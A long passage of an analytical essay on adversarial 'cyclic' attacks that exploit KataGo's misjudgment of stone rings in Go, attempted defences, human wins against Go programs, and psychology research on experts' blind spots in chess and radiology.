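This attack used the bamboo joint, a shape in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. The shape normally connects the pairs securely, because if the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the defender can play at the other. The adversary led KataGo to build a ring containing several of these joints and then threatened to cut one. KataGo made the usual connecting move, which filled one of the ring's last liberties, and the adversary captured the whole ring. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing one of the many adversary stones that had only one liberty left.

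The bamboo-joint adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. The other new adversary started from the fully trained original adversary and opened its games by passing several times. It won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The table lists the main adaptive attacks on both kinds of ring training, and the gift attack. Its last column compares the adversary's total training, including that of the network it started from, with the victim's.

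| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training as share of victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, May 2023 | ring at the side | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Official, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Official, December 2023 | ring with a fixed inner shape | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Official, December 2023 | ring with a fixed inner shape | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
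| Official, May 2024 | large ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Official, May 2024 | large ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | ninth adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | bamboo joints | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | bamboo joints | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | opening passes | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | opening passes | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

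The adversaries used 600 visits per move, slightly more than KataGo when it used 512. To check whether this explained the results, Tseng and colleagues cut the search of the two new adversaries and the gift adversary to 64 visits. The three still won between 55% and 91% of their games, and between 13% and 29% without any search.

The low win rates at 4,096 visits suggest that the nine rounds made KataGo harder to attack. But they do not show that it was safe at that setting, because the ninth adversary won most of its games there. Adversary training is also hard to predict, since the original adversary learned to beat deep search only late in its training.

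In this experiment, KataGo played 18% of its training games against ring attacks and still lost to new ones, which weakens the argument that the official repair failed only because so few games contained rings. But the defence training used only about 1% of the computing spent on the original network and covered only nine adversaries, so Wu's argument about the variety of rings remains plausible.

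Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Since defending against any one known attack takes little computing, Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. The defence also weakened ordinary play somewhat. The 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final victim at 4,096 visits, though both were far above human level.

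### A different kind of network

The third defence changed the network's design. The programs known to be vulnerable to the cyclic attack used convolutional networks, although two have secret code and can only be said to have probably used them. Each convolutional layer combines information from neighbouring points, so it can take many layers to relate stones on opposite sides of a ring. KataGo has extra components that gather information from the whole board, but Wu had suggested that its network might still learn to judge groups by a local method that fails on large rings.

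A vision transformer divides the board into small patches, and each layer can relate any patch to any other. If convolution caused the weakness, a transformer should be much better than a convolutional network at judging rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer from scratch by self-play, using much the same method as KataGo.

FAR AI's *Vision transformer* estimates that its program reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits and became superhuman at 65,536. With parallel search, which weakens it slightly, the program won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other after misplaying the flying dagger opening. The researchers did not have KataGo's special training positions for that opening, and their program developed a similar weakness.

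The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, without having played it before. A retrained version won 78% at 65,536 visits. The retrained adversary had more total training than the transformer, whose training run was short, but the retraining itself took less computing than training the transformer.

Tseng and colleagues also trained a convolutional network by the same method. It was highly vulnerable to the adversary trained against the transformer, so that attack did not depend on a flaw specific to transformers. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they grew stronger. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower level of play, which may mean that transformers are slightly more robust.

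The retrained adversary still often beat the transformer on 13×13 boards, and the transformer also misjudged an 11×11 position that the researchers built by hand. These results are evidence against the objection that 16 layers are too few to analyse a large ring. If that were the problem, the transformer should do much better on smaller boards, where the same layers have less to analyse.

Black was winning in that position, but at 512 visits the transformer's estimate of White's winning chance averaged 79.9% over ten trials. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right. At 2,048 visits, its estimate for the original position was also correct, with White at 6.5%. More search corrected the error here, but the change of one stone shows that the ring had caused it.

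These results show that the weakness can occur without convolution, though a much deeper transformer or some other design might still remove it.

### Combining the two designs

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, tested ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They trained it on a million games between strong human players and compared it with a purely convolutional network trained on the same games.

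They first tested both networks on 24 games between the original cyclic adversary and KataGo. The networks had to predict who would end up owning each part of the board. ResTNet's average squared error was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the convolutional network. Each network then played the adversary 30 times from each of 24 openings that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70.4% of its 720 games, while ResTNet lost 23.9%.

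ResTNet was also better at judging ladders, in which one player chases a group in a zigzag across the board and a distant stone can decide whether the group escapes. Ju and colleagues froze each network and trained a small additional output to predict the ladder's result from the network's internal information. The predictions were 80.0% accurate for ResTNet and 59.2% accurate for the other network. ResTNet therefore seems to have been better at using information from distant parts of the board in general, not only at recognising rings.

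This is good evidence that network design affects how well a program handles rings. But the adversary did not train against ResTNet, so the result is comparable to KataGo's wins over the original adversary after the first repair, not to its results against retrained adversaries. A loss rate of 23.9% against an unchanged adversary is still high.

The convolutional network lost most of the ring positions even though it had learned from human games and not from self-play. This is some evidence against self-play being the only cause of the weakness. The evidence is limited, because the openings came from an attack on KataGo and both networks were much smaller than KataGo's strongest ones.

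### KataGo's networks today

In May 2024, KataGo introduced a larger type of network, which Tseng and colleagues did not test because they would have had to rework their software. According to KataGo's training site, a still larger network released in April 2026 became the strongest in the main training run. KataGo released transformer networks in summer 2026, and the analysis service AI Sensei now uses the strongest of these, according to its *Transformers are here*.

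None of this shows how well the newer networks handle rings. The updates on KataGo's site cover strength, speed and technical changes, but no tests against cyclic attacks. AI Sensei, a vendor, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights, but this describes ordinary analysis, not play against adversaries. In the April 2025 version of their study, Tseng and colleagues report that none of their defences withstood adaptive attacks, but the newest official network they attacked was from May 2024.

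That network appears to be the latest official one with a published adaptive attack, which won 56% of games at 65,536 visits. I think the current networks are probably still vulnerable to a newly trained ring attack, because every repair tested this way has failed and Wu still describes the problem as unsolved. The switch to transformers is not a strong reason to think otherwise, because the earlier transformer did so badly. But the new networks are much stronger, and an attack on them might need far more compute or work only at low search. Testing them against the old adversaries would not settle this, because KataGo's earlier repairs also stopped the attacks they targeted but failed against new ones.

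## Games between people and superhuman programs

No person can play a million practice games against KataGo, so human wins are a useful check on the results from trained adversaries. If someone can learn an attack and carry it out alone, the attack doesn't depend on long calculations that only a computer can do. People have beaten Go programs in two very different ways. Some led the program into a known mistake, while others won by playing well, though the most recent of these wins was with a handicap.

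### Learning the attack by hand

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang's team, learned the cyclic attack by studying the adversary's games, then played it without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues report that he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones. He also beat Leela Zero, and KataGo when it used 100,000 visits per move.

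An older way to beat a program was to find a game it had lost and replay the important moves. This works only while the program keeps making the same replies. Pelrine had learned a general plan of slowly surrounding a ring of the program's stones, and he could adapt it during each game.

In an online discussion of the attack that included Wu, a member of Wang's team pointed to a player on the Chinese video site Bilibili who appears to have repeated the nine-stone wins against several versions of KataGo. Wu also gave positions with rings to three other self-play programs, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three badly misjudged them.

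Tseng and colleagues report that a human expert can still reproduce the attacks their adversaries found against KataGo's networks after the official repairs. They add that someone who understands the cyclic attack can easily tell a novice how to defend against it. People can thus apply the idea to different rings, both in attack and in defense.

Ke Jie's remarks of August 2026 probably refer to the same weakness. According to 凤凰网, he said in a livestream that researchers had set very weak programs against strong ones, and people then found they could copy the method. The player makes chaotic moves, which the program follows, and gradually wears it down. Ke said this works even when the program gets nine stones. He called it winning through a bug rather than strength, and said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo in 2017 if he had known about it.

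Ke's history of the method matches the cyclic attack, and so do the nine stones, although the report does not mention rings. "Chaotic" describes how the moves look to a strong player, but it would mislead anyone trying to copy the attack, because the attacker has to complete a long encirclement without letting the ring escape. The claim about 2017 is plausible because many similar programs misjudge rings, but DeepMind never released AlphaGo for anyone to test. Ke said that the best current programs can be beaten, but the report doesn't name a network or describe a game, so his remarks don't settle whether KataGo's newest networks are still vulnerable.

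### Lee Sedol's fourth game

Lee Sedol lost the first three games of his match against AlphaGo, then won the fourth on 13 March 2016. Fortune's *Striking Back Against the Machine* (2016) covered the result that day. Lee had no copy of the program to practise against and no list of its failures. His move 78 in that game was a wedge, a stone placed between two of the opponent's. According to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), the move was outside what AlphaGo had calculated, and the program then made several elementary mistakes before resigning.

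AlphaGo may have overlooked the wedge because its policy network gave the move a very low probability, so the search barely examined it. The elementary mistakes AlphaGo made afterward resemble KataGo's failures more than this oversight does, because a much weaker player might have avoided them.

A blind spot by definition produces errors repeatedly, so one game cannot establish one. Lee lost the fifth game, and AlphaGo's successor won 60 online games in a row before it beat Ke Jie, so strong players who were trying to win with good moves did not find a reliable way to reproduce the failure. Lee's win also depended on a move that is still famous among professionals, whereas the cyclic attack follows a plan that can be explained to an amateur.

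### Shin Jinseo's series

Shin Jinseo's match against KataGo in July 2026 was the clearest recent attempt to beat a top program by playing well. He received two handicap stones in every game. Lantz, in *go lives*, calls this a slight advantage, roughly one extra move at the start, but it is large in points. 凤凰网, citing Yonhap, puts Shin's lead at the start of the third game at 18.5 points and his chance of winning at 99%. Such estimates assume that both sides will play as well as a program, and in practice Shin had beaten KataGo only with three stones, never with two.

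The organisers also limited how much KataGo could compute. Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds for each move, while KataGo had 20 seconds for every move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. It ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, which are sold for home computers. Go Magic explains that the handicap and time limits were meant to give both sides a roughly equal chance, though most observers thought even one win would be a good result for Shin.

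Shin lost the first game badly. KataGo made an unusual choice on the third move, and Shin said afterwards that all his preparation had come to nothing and that he had wanted to ask for a restart. He played cautiously and made no clear mistake in the opening, but his lead shrank. At move 90 he made a small error, which KataGo exploited with its next move. Shin then had to try to kill a white group in the centre, but failed. He eventually lost a large group of his own and resigned.

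For the second game Shin chose the flying dagger, a corner opening that had been a known weakness of KataGo's, though KataGo had since trained on it. According to 羊城晚报, he chose it because a long, well-studied sequence fills much of the board and leaves KataGo less room to catch up. The plan worked in the opening. In the middle of the game Shin thought for a while that he was losing, but he won by 4.5 points after almost five hours.

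In the third game, Shin avoided large fights, secured territory, and launched an attack at move 80 that gave him a strong position from the top of the board to the centre. *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (천, 2026) reports that he won by 11.5 points in 221 moves. The game involved neither a ring nor a sudden, severe misjudgment by KataGo. Shin started ahead and lost only part of his lead.

Shin credited a change of style, saying he had stopped imitating AI and played his own Go, according to 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026). *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*, an unsigned article from Live in the Future, tries to measure the effect by subtracting his winning margins from the value of the handicap. It estimates that KataGo outplayed him by more than 18 points in the first game, 13.5 in the second and about 7 in the third, and argues that the gap shrank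 because he stopped fighting.

The evidence for this is weak. According to 羊城晚报, Shin was already trying to avoid fights in the first game, and the surprise on the third move and the error at move 90 explain the loss at least as well. The final margin is also a poor measure of how well each side played, since a player who is safely ahead can give up points without risking the win.

Shin offered another explanation, that KataGo is "too perfect" and does not gamble on unlikely moves when it is behind. This fits how its search works. The search evaluates moves against the opponent's best reply, so it tends to reject traps, even ones that a tired human would fall into. Unlike the adversaries trained against it, KataGo had no model of its particular opponent.

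Many headlines left out the handicap, including PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. That article's opening sentence calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine had done so years earlier without handicap stones. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) mentions the two stones in its headline and more carefully calls Shin the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game. Shin says that nobody can currently beat AI on even terms, evidently meaning by ordinary good play.

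### Needing two stones and giving nine

Shin, the best player in the world, needed two extra stones to compete with KataGo. Pelrine, who is much weaker than Shin, could give KataGo nine. These handicaps can't measure a single quantity called strength, because then Pelrine should be able to give Shin about eleven stones.

Handicap stones measure strength when many small differences decide a game. The stronger player gains a point or two here and there, and the handicap offsets the total. But a player using the cyclic attack can lose points on almost every move and still win, because capturing one huge group outweighs those losses and even a handicap that would decide any ordinary game.

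The extra stones may not help KataGo detect the danger, because they lead it to rate the position as won from the start, and overconfidence is probably one reason it misses the danger at all.

The comparison is not exact. Pelrine played older networks, while Shin's opponent had years of further training, including practice with rings. A fair comparison would have Pelrine play the 2026 program with the same hardware and time limits. Even so, the difference in results is too large for these details alone to explain. Years of training might have added a few stones to KataGo's ordinary strength, but that would not explain how the weaker player won while giving it nine stones.

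The weakness is therefore very severe, but good players rarely run into it. Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe arise in fewer than 0.1% of games, which puts the chance of meeting one in a three-game series below 0.3%. In top professional play, he estimates, a notable case comes up only every few years. Shin's match was therefore very unlikely to reveal whether KataGo still misjudges rings unless he deliberately tried to build one.

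### Few games on chosen terms

Three games are also weak evidence of how Shin and KataGo compare under the terms they played on. A player with a 25% chance of winning each game would still win at least two of three about 16% of the time. Treating the games as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 99% for Shin's chance of winning a game, but they were not really independent, because he changed his plan after the first loss. His practice record suggests that his chance was lower than two in three, though practice games may have been faster and less serious.

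The result also depended on the match conditions. Shin would probably have lost with a one-stone handicap and might have won easily with three. KataGo would have been harder to beat with more time per move or better hardware. The organisers wanted an even contest, so a close score mainly suggests that they chose the handicap well.

Pelrine's win rate of more than 90% is strong evidence that the attack works, but he had studied games in which KataGo had already failed, and the bot could not learn from its defeats. A human opponent who had lost one large ring would watch for the attack in the next game. Shin also prepared with KataGo, reportedly spending more than ten hours a day with AI programs, but he was studying how they play well and had no record of their mistakes like the one Pelrine used.

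Participants in the discussion with Wu disagreed about whether such a win should be credited to the person or the computer that found the plan. One argued that it is ordinary preparation, like studying the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's games with a program and finding a flaw in an opening he likes. Another replied that if the preparation took millions of queries to a simulated Carlsen, it would be doubtful who had beaten him. The first participant answered that a person can memorise only a general idea and still has to apply it at the board. That seems right for Pelrine, who had to build a new ring in each game.

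The same participant predicted that a search of this kind would find flaws in Carlsen's play too, but that only another very strong player could exploit them. Carlsen's flaws would then differ from KataGo's weakness, which lets a far weaker player win even after giving the program a nine-stone handicap. This prediction is a guess, since nobody has run such a search against a human champion.

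## Laboratory experiments on the blind spots of experts

Psychologists have looked for blind spots in strong players by building positions they expected the players to get wrong and counting how many did. These experiments are far smaller than the search against KataGo, but unlike matches between people and programs, they let the experimenter show a player the same position again with the source of the error removed, to find out whether the player was able to get it right.

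### A familiar mate that hides a shorter one

The method comes from the psychologist Abraham Luchins, who in 1942 asked people to measure out water with three jugs. Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One* gives an example with jugs of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100. The solution is to fill the 127-unit jug, then pour off enough to fill the 21-unit jug once and the 3-unit jug twice. After several similar problems, Luchins gave people jugs of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The same steps still work, but filling the 23-unit jug and pouring off 3 units is quicker.

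After practising one method, over 80% of the people Luchins tested missed a quicker one. When he then set a problem that only the quicker method could solve, 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who had not practised the old method. This was the first demonstration of the Einstellung effect.

A few minutes of practice with jugs does not make anyone an expert, so Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of Experts*, studied chess players instead. Strong players come to the experiment with familiar solutions, and ratings measure their strength. On the scale used in the study, the average rating is 1500 and the standard deviation is 200 points, so a player rated 2100 is three standard deviations above average.

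In the main position, White could force checkmate, an attack on the king that the opponent cannot escape, in two ways. One was the smothered mate, a five-move sequence that young players learn early. White sacrifices the queen, forcing a black rook to capture it and block the king's last escape square, and then mates with a knight. The other took three moves and didn't sacrifice the queen, but it was less familiar. Both began with the same move, so a player had to look one move ahead to see the difference.

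The researchers showed this position to 34 experts and asked them to think aloud while looking for the shortest way to win, with no time limit. Anyone who missed the three-move mate then saw a control position, in which the researchers had moved one black bishop to guard the square the knight needed. This ruled out the smothered mate but left the three-move mate intact. Another 24 players, from average strength to two standard deviations above it, saw only the control position.

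| Level | Standard deviations above average | Players | Found the short mate when both were possible | Found it in the control position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 5.5 | 6 | 100% | not needed |
| International master | 5 | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 4 | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate master | 3 | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | 8 | not shown | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | 8 | not shown | 13% |
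| Class C | 0 | 8 | not shown | 0% |

Every expert noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter solution. The median search lasted between 7 and 10 seconds at every level, whether or not the player found one.

To measure the size of the effect, Bilalić and colleagues looked for weaker players who did about as well in a control position without the familiar mate as the experts did with it. When both mates were possible, international masters found the short one 50% of the time, close to the 63% for Class A players in the control position. Masters found it 18% of the time, close to the 13% for Class B players, and candidate masters never found it, like Class C players. The experts in each pair were about three standard deviations, or 600 rating points, stronger than the weaker players, so the familiar mate had lowered their performance by about that much.

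The estimate from this position alone is rough, because the 50% is three players out of six and the 13% is one out of eight. The match between candidate masters and Class C players is weak evidence, because both groups were at zero and a harder or easier position might have separated them. The "three standard deviations" apply only to finding one move in one position, so they do not mean that a master under the Einstellung effect plays a whole game like a beginner.

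The strongest players were the least affected. In a statistical model fitted to the results, the chance of finding the short mate was 64% for a typical grandmaster, 32% for an international master, 12% for a master and 1% for a candidate master. All six grandmasters found it, but that result is compatible with a true rate as low as 54%, so the experiment can't show that grandmasters are immune to the effect.

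Other experts underestimated the effect. The researchers showed both solutions to 12 players of about master strength and asked them how many others would find the short one. They guessed 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters, and one said that no master would miss it. In fact, 18% of masters and no candidate masters found it.

### Moves the players could find but didn't

All 23 experts who had missed the short mate found it in the control position. They therefore had the knowledge to recognise and calculate it, but had not used that knowledge a few minutes earlier in an almost identical position where the smothered mate was available.

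The familiar idea from the first position seems to have kept slowing experts down in the second, where it no longer worked. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) reports that experts who went straight to the control position solved it in 37 seconds, while equally strong experts who had first seen the position with both mates took 78.

A more serious complication is that some candidate masters may have stopped searching too early because they already had a forced win. They settled for the smothered mate after a median of 8 seconds, but in the control position they needed an average of 120 seconds to find the short mate. Bilalić and colleagues argue that lack of effort doesn't explain the misses, because the players who found the short mate had searched no longer than those who missed it. That is a good reason to think effort doesn't explain why grandmasters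 did better, but it doesn't show that the candidate masters would still have missed the short mate after two minutes.

### Positions closer to an ordinary game

The smothered mate is one of the most memorable patterns in chess, and few games offer a choice between two forced mates, so the second experiment used five positions in which a familiar move gave a clear advantage and a less obvious move gave a larger one. In one of them, a knight check wins material, but giving up the queen forces mate. This time the researchers asked for the best move, as in a real game, instead of the shortest win, and allowed five minutes.

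They tested 36 new experts, 12 at each of three levels, and gave the control versions, which lacked the familiar move, to the same 24 weaker players as before. One position was so easy that every expert solved it. On the other four, international masters and grandmasters found the best move 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. In the control versions, Class A players found the best move 91% of the time, Class B players 66% and Class C players 47%.

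The gap is again about three standard deviations, and the evidence is better here because each figure is based on four positions and no figure is zero. As before, experts who missed a best move found it in the control version. Candidate masters had no trouble with the easy position, but fewer than half of the Class C players found the best move there while the familiar one was available. Whether a familiar move blocks a better one therefore depends on how hard the better one is for that player.

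Stronger players more often saw the best move straight away. International masters and grandmasters did so half the time, and candidate masters only 9% of the time. Stronger players were also more likely to recover when they saw the familiar move first. In the three positions where some players saw the best move at once, international masters and grandmasters recovered in 11 of 12 such cases, masters in 13 of 24 and candidate masters in 11 of 32.

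In a third experiment, on long-term plans, the researchers showed 12 specialists in one opening three similar positions, the last taken from a real game. In the first, a certain pawn advance is the right plan. In the second, a bishop stands on a different square, which makes the advance bad, as every specialist knew. In the third, the bishop is still on the bad square, but a knight has also moved and the advance works again. Four of the five grandmasters found it. The fifth grandmaster and the seven other players did not, although they had ten minutes.

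Most of these specialists mentioned the right plan but rejected it because, on the basis of one bishop, they judged the resulting position to be worse than it was. Misjudging a plan they had considered is closer to KataGo's misjudgment of rings than to overlooking a mate. But the third experiment had no control position, so it can't show that the players who failed had the knowledge to judge the plan correctly.

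### Where the players looked

The players who missed the short mate said they had searched for one. To check, the researchers recorded the eye movements of two new groups of candidate masters. Nobody in the group shown the position with both mates found the short one, while everyone in the group shown only the control position did.

Players in the first group looked mainly at the squares involved in the smothered mate, even while they said they were looking for something else, and spent little time on the squares that mattered for the short mate. Players in the control group at first divided their attention about equally, then concentrated on the important squares shortly before they gave the solution. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the first idea directs attention to whatever fits it, so players who believe they are searching with an open mind keep finding reasons to be satisfied with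 it.

The group given the position with both mates had only five players, according to a Scientific American article by Bilalić and McLeod. When the researchers told these players that there had been a quicker mate, one replied that this was impossible and that it must be a different problem. This reaction shows that the players' own reports were honest but wrong, so asking them whether they had considered the alternatives would not have revealed the failure.

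Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, repeated the eye tracking with 17 experts (average rating about 2220) and 17 unrated club players. In their first position, a bishop check in one corner looked like the start of a familiar mate. The mate did not work, but the check was still a good move. The best move was elsewhere on the board.

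Eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 club players chose the bishop check. Both groups of eight kept looking at that corner until they answered. The nine experts who chose the best move gradually looked elsewhere, although they also glanced back at the corner more often. Some of them said in interviews that they had been working out how the better move would help their pieces there. A player who spends a long time looking at a region is therefore not always stuck on it, and the original eye tracking had measured only time.

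According to the interviews, two of the eight experts who chose the check, and four of the eight club players, believed that it led to mate. These players had misread the position rather than settled for a second-best move, and they were lucky that the move was good anyway.

### When the familiar move loses

Sheridan and Reingold also built three positions in which the familiar move was a blunder. No expert played it in any of them, and most club players avoided it too. Both groups looked first at the corner with the familiar move, then looked elsewhere.

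The likely reason is that when the familiar move is a blunder, a player who looks a little further ahead sees that it loses material and starts looking for another move. If the familiar move is good but second-best, the player sees no such problem. This fits the earlier experiments, where the smothered mate was a forced win and the players had no reason to distrust it.

So this blind spot usually makes the expert miss the best move but not lose the game. A player who mates in five moves instead of three still wins. KataGo's ring error is far more serious because it turns an overwhelming lead into a lost game. Both errors persist because the player detects no sign of trouble, but the chess players were right to think they were winning, while KataGo's estimate of its winning chances, above 99%, was wrong.

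A familiar move that loses can evidently still tempt a master if its refutation is hard enough to see. In one of the four positions in Bilalić and colleagues' second experiment, the familiar rook capture loses by force. All 36 players noticed the capture first, and only 13% of candidate masters, 67% of masters and 75% of the strongest group found the best move. The published figures don't show how many players chose the capture, but the strongest and weakest groups both had their lowest scores of the four positions here.

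There are also reasons to be cautious about the experts' perfect record in the three blunder positions. It covers only 51 choices, all in positions that the researchers had built. The players always saw the position with the good familiar move before the three with the bad ones, so they may have become more careful. And because only one position had a good familiar move, the effect of that move can't be separated from everything else that made the position hard.

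### Radiologists and a gorilla

A similar failure occurs in professions where missing something can be dangerous. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancer. They inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last set. The idea came from a well-known experiment in which about half of the people counting passes in a basketball video failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the players.

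Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. All 25 people without medical training missed it too, though they were much worse at finding nodules. Psychologists call missing the gorilla in this way inattentional blindness, which means failing to notice something plainly visible but unexpected while attending to something else.

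*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews the studies that followed. Ann-Christin and colleagues showed 51 chiropractic students a series of X-rays, three of which contained a gorilla, and between 10% and 20% of the students noticed each one. *Inattentional blindness in anesthesiology* (De Cassai, Negro and colleagues, 2021) describes an online survey about preparing patients for surgery that included a chest X-ray with a gorilla's head in it. Only 34 of 699 respondents reported the gorilla, and experience made little difference. The share who missed it was probably smaller than this suggests, because the survey asked only whether people had any comments on the case, and some who saw the gorilla may not have bothered to mention it.

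These results are consistent, but radiologists never need to find a gorilla in a patient's lungs, and missing one does not make them worse at finding nodules. A study by Williams and colleagues, also in the review, is more worrying because it tested findings that matter to patients. They asked 50 radiologists to look for lung nodules in chest scans, and the last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Two-thirds of the radiologists did not report the mass, and 30% did not report the lymph nodes. Hults and colleagues point out that noticing one unexpected finding could affect the chance of noticing the other, so neither figure measures inattentional blindness alone.

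The review also describes a medical version of the control position. Neuroradiologists who read brain scans in the routine way missed lesions in 21 of 60 patients known to have them. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients. The lesions were visible to a trained reader who was looking for them. But this design is weaker than the chess design, in which the same person failed and then succeeded.

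"Failed to see" may also be too strong. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) reports experiments with more than 25,000 people. Participants who said they had noticed nothing could still, as a group, answer questions about the unreported object's features better than chance, so some information about it had reached them.

### Comparing the experts with KataGo

The five tests from the start give a fairly clear picture of the chess players, and on several of them they differ from KataGo.

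Weaker players also made the error, and did well only in the control positions, where nothing tempted them. When Bilalić and colleagues showed the position with both mates to several players below candidate master, all of them missed the short one. Such players also did much worse than candidate masters in the second experiment. In these chess positions, stronger players never made more errors than weaker ones, whereas amateurs handle rings better than KataGo does.

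There is at least one exception outside chess. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, blended a large gorilla into a fingerprint so that it looked like thickened ridges, which fingerprint analysts learn to ignore. Nine of 20 novices noticed it, but only two of 20 professional analysts did, even though the analysts studied the prints for longer. The difference disappears if we count only the people who mentioned the gorilla before the researchers asked about it. The analysts also did no worse than the novices when the gorilla was small and at the edge of the print. Across 14 studies, Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022), in *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, found that 56% of experts and 62% of novices missed the unexpected object, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Expertise can make a person miss what a beginner sees, but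 this seems uncommon, and the fingerprint analysts missed something irrelevant to their work. They were right about 93% of the fingerprint comparisons, against 69% for the novices.

Nobody has properly tested whether more thinking removes the error. The experts had unlimited time for the position with the two mates but stopped after a few seconds. Their eye movements suggest that they would have spent part of any extra time on the same squares. KataGo, by contrast, loses to the cyclic attack even after examining ten million positions for a single move. A fair comparison would need experts who keep searching for an hour.

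The human evidence is strongest on whether errors come from missing knowledge, because the experiments included control positions. The comparable experiment on KataGo, changing one stone to break the ring, is harder to interpret. Moving the bishop in the chess position removes a distraction and leaves the player the same mate to find, whereas breaking the ring removes what KataGo has to evaluate. A correct estimate afterwards therefore does not prove that KataGo could evaluate the ring. Finding out whether a Go program also contains knowledge that it fails to use would require studying the inside of the network.

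Correcting one of a person's blind spots does not always correct related ones. Bilalić and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma, who gave 12 players a position with a smothered mate and two shorter mates. Ten of them missed both shorter ones. Half of the players then practised problems with one of the shorter mates, and half with the other. When they saw the original position again, each group used the mate it had practised and overlooked the other. Similarly, KataGo's repairs dealt with known rings but left it vulnerable to others. But Saariluoma had told the players to find a mate as fast as possible, so they had little reason to keep looking, and nobody had explained to them what they had missed. People who have had the cyclic attack explained to them easily defend against new rings. No one has given chess players a comparable lesson about the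 Einstellung effect and then tested them on new positions.

The researchers put very little effort into finding these failures. They took some positions from earlier work and made others by hand, sometimes with advice from a strong player, and they tested between 5 and 36 experts at a time. They chose positions where they expected a familiar move to tempt people, so the 82% failure rate among masters does not measure how often masters miss such moves in their games. Only large collections of games can show that. The rate is not the worst case either, because no opponent was steering the game toward such positions and nobody kept altering a position until the grandmasters failed as well.

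Bilalić and McLeod write in Scientific American that "even the grand masters failed when we made the situation tricky enough", which is the only hint of what a harder search for experts' blind spots would find.

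## Errors measured against perfect or stronger play

Counting the errors that players make in their own games requires a standard for judging each move. Computers have worked out perfect play for chess endings with few pieces and for some simpler games, so the moves of people and programs can be judged by the same standard there. Elsewhere, the best standard is the play of a stronger program, which can also be wrong.

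### Solved chess endings

A computer solves chess endings by working backwards from checkmate. It first lists every position in which one side is mated. If a player can move into a position that is lost for the opponent, the player is winning. If every legal move leads to a position that the opponent wins, the player is losing. The computer repeats these two steps until it finds no more wins or losses, and the remaining positions are draws. The finished list, called a tablebase, covers every position up to a certain number of pieces, counting kings and pawns. A free tablebase now exists for seven pieces, according to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, an announcement on the chess site Lichess.

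For example, suppose Black has only a king, in the corner at a8. White has a king, a bishop on dark squares, and a pawn on the same edge of the board as Black's king, which must reach a8 to promote. White is far ahead in material, but a8 is a light square, so the bishop can never drive the king out. The tablebase lists the position as a draw. If White had a winning position and exchanged pieces to reach this one, the exchange was an error.

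An error in this sense is a move that worsens the result under perfect play, turning a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Winning slowly does not count as an error, and a player in a lost position cannot make one.

### Difficulty, skill and time

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2017), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, applied this definition to real games. They collected positions with at most six pieces from about 200 million amateur games on an internet server and about a million tournament games between the world's strongest players. After removing positions where no error was possible, they had 24.6 million amateur decisions and 880,000 top-level ones.

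Their main measure of difficulty is the share of legal moves that are errors. If a player has 20 legal moves and 10 of them throw away the win, the share is 0.5. Calling this share β, they found that a simple formula roughly predicts how often players err:

error rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

Here c is how many times more likely a player is to choose a given sound move than a given bad one. The best-fitting value of c was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players. When half the legal moves are bad, the formula gives an error rate of about 6% for amateurs and 1% for top players. When nine in ten are bad, the rate is about 38% for amateurs and 8% for top players.

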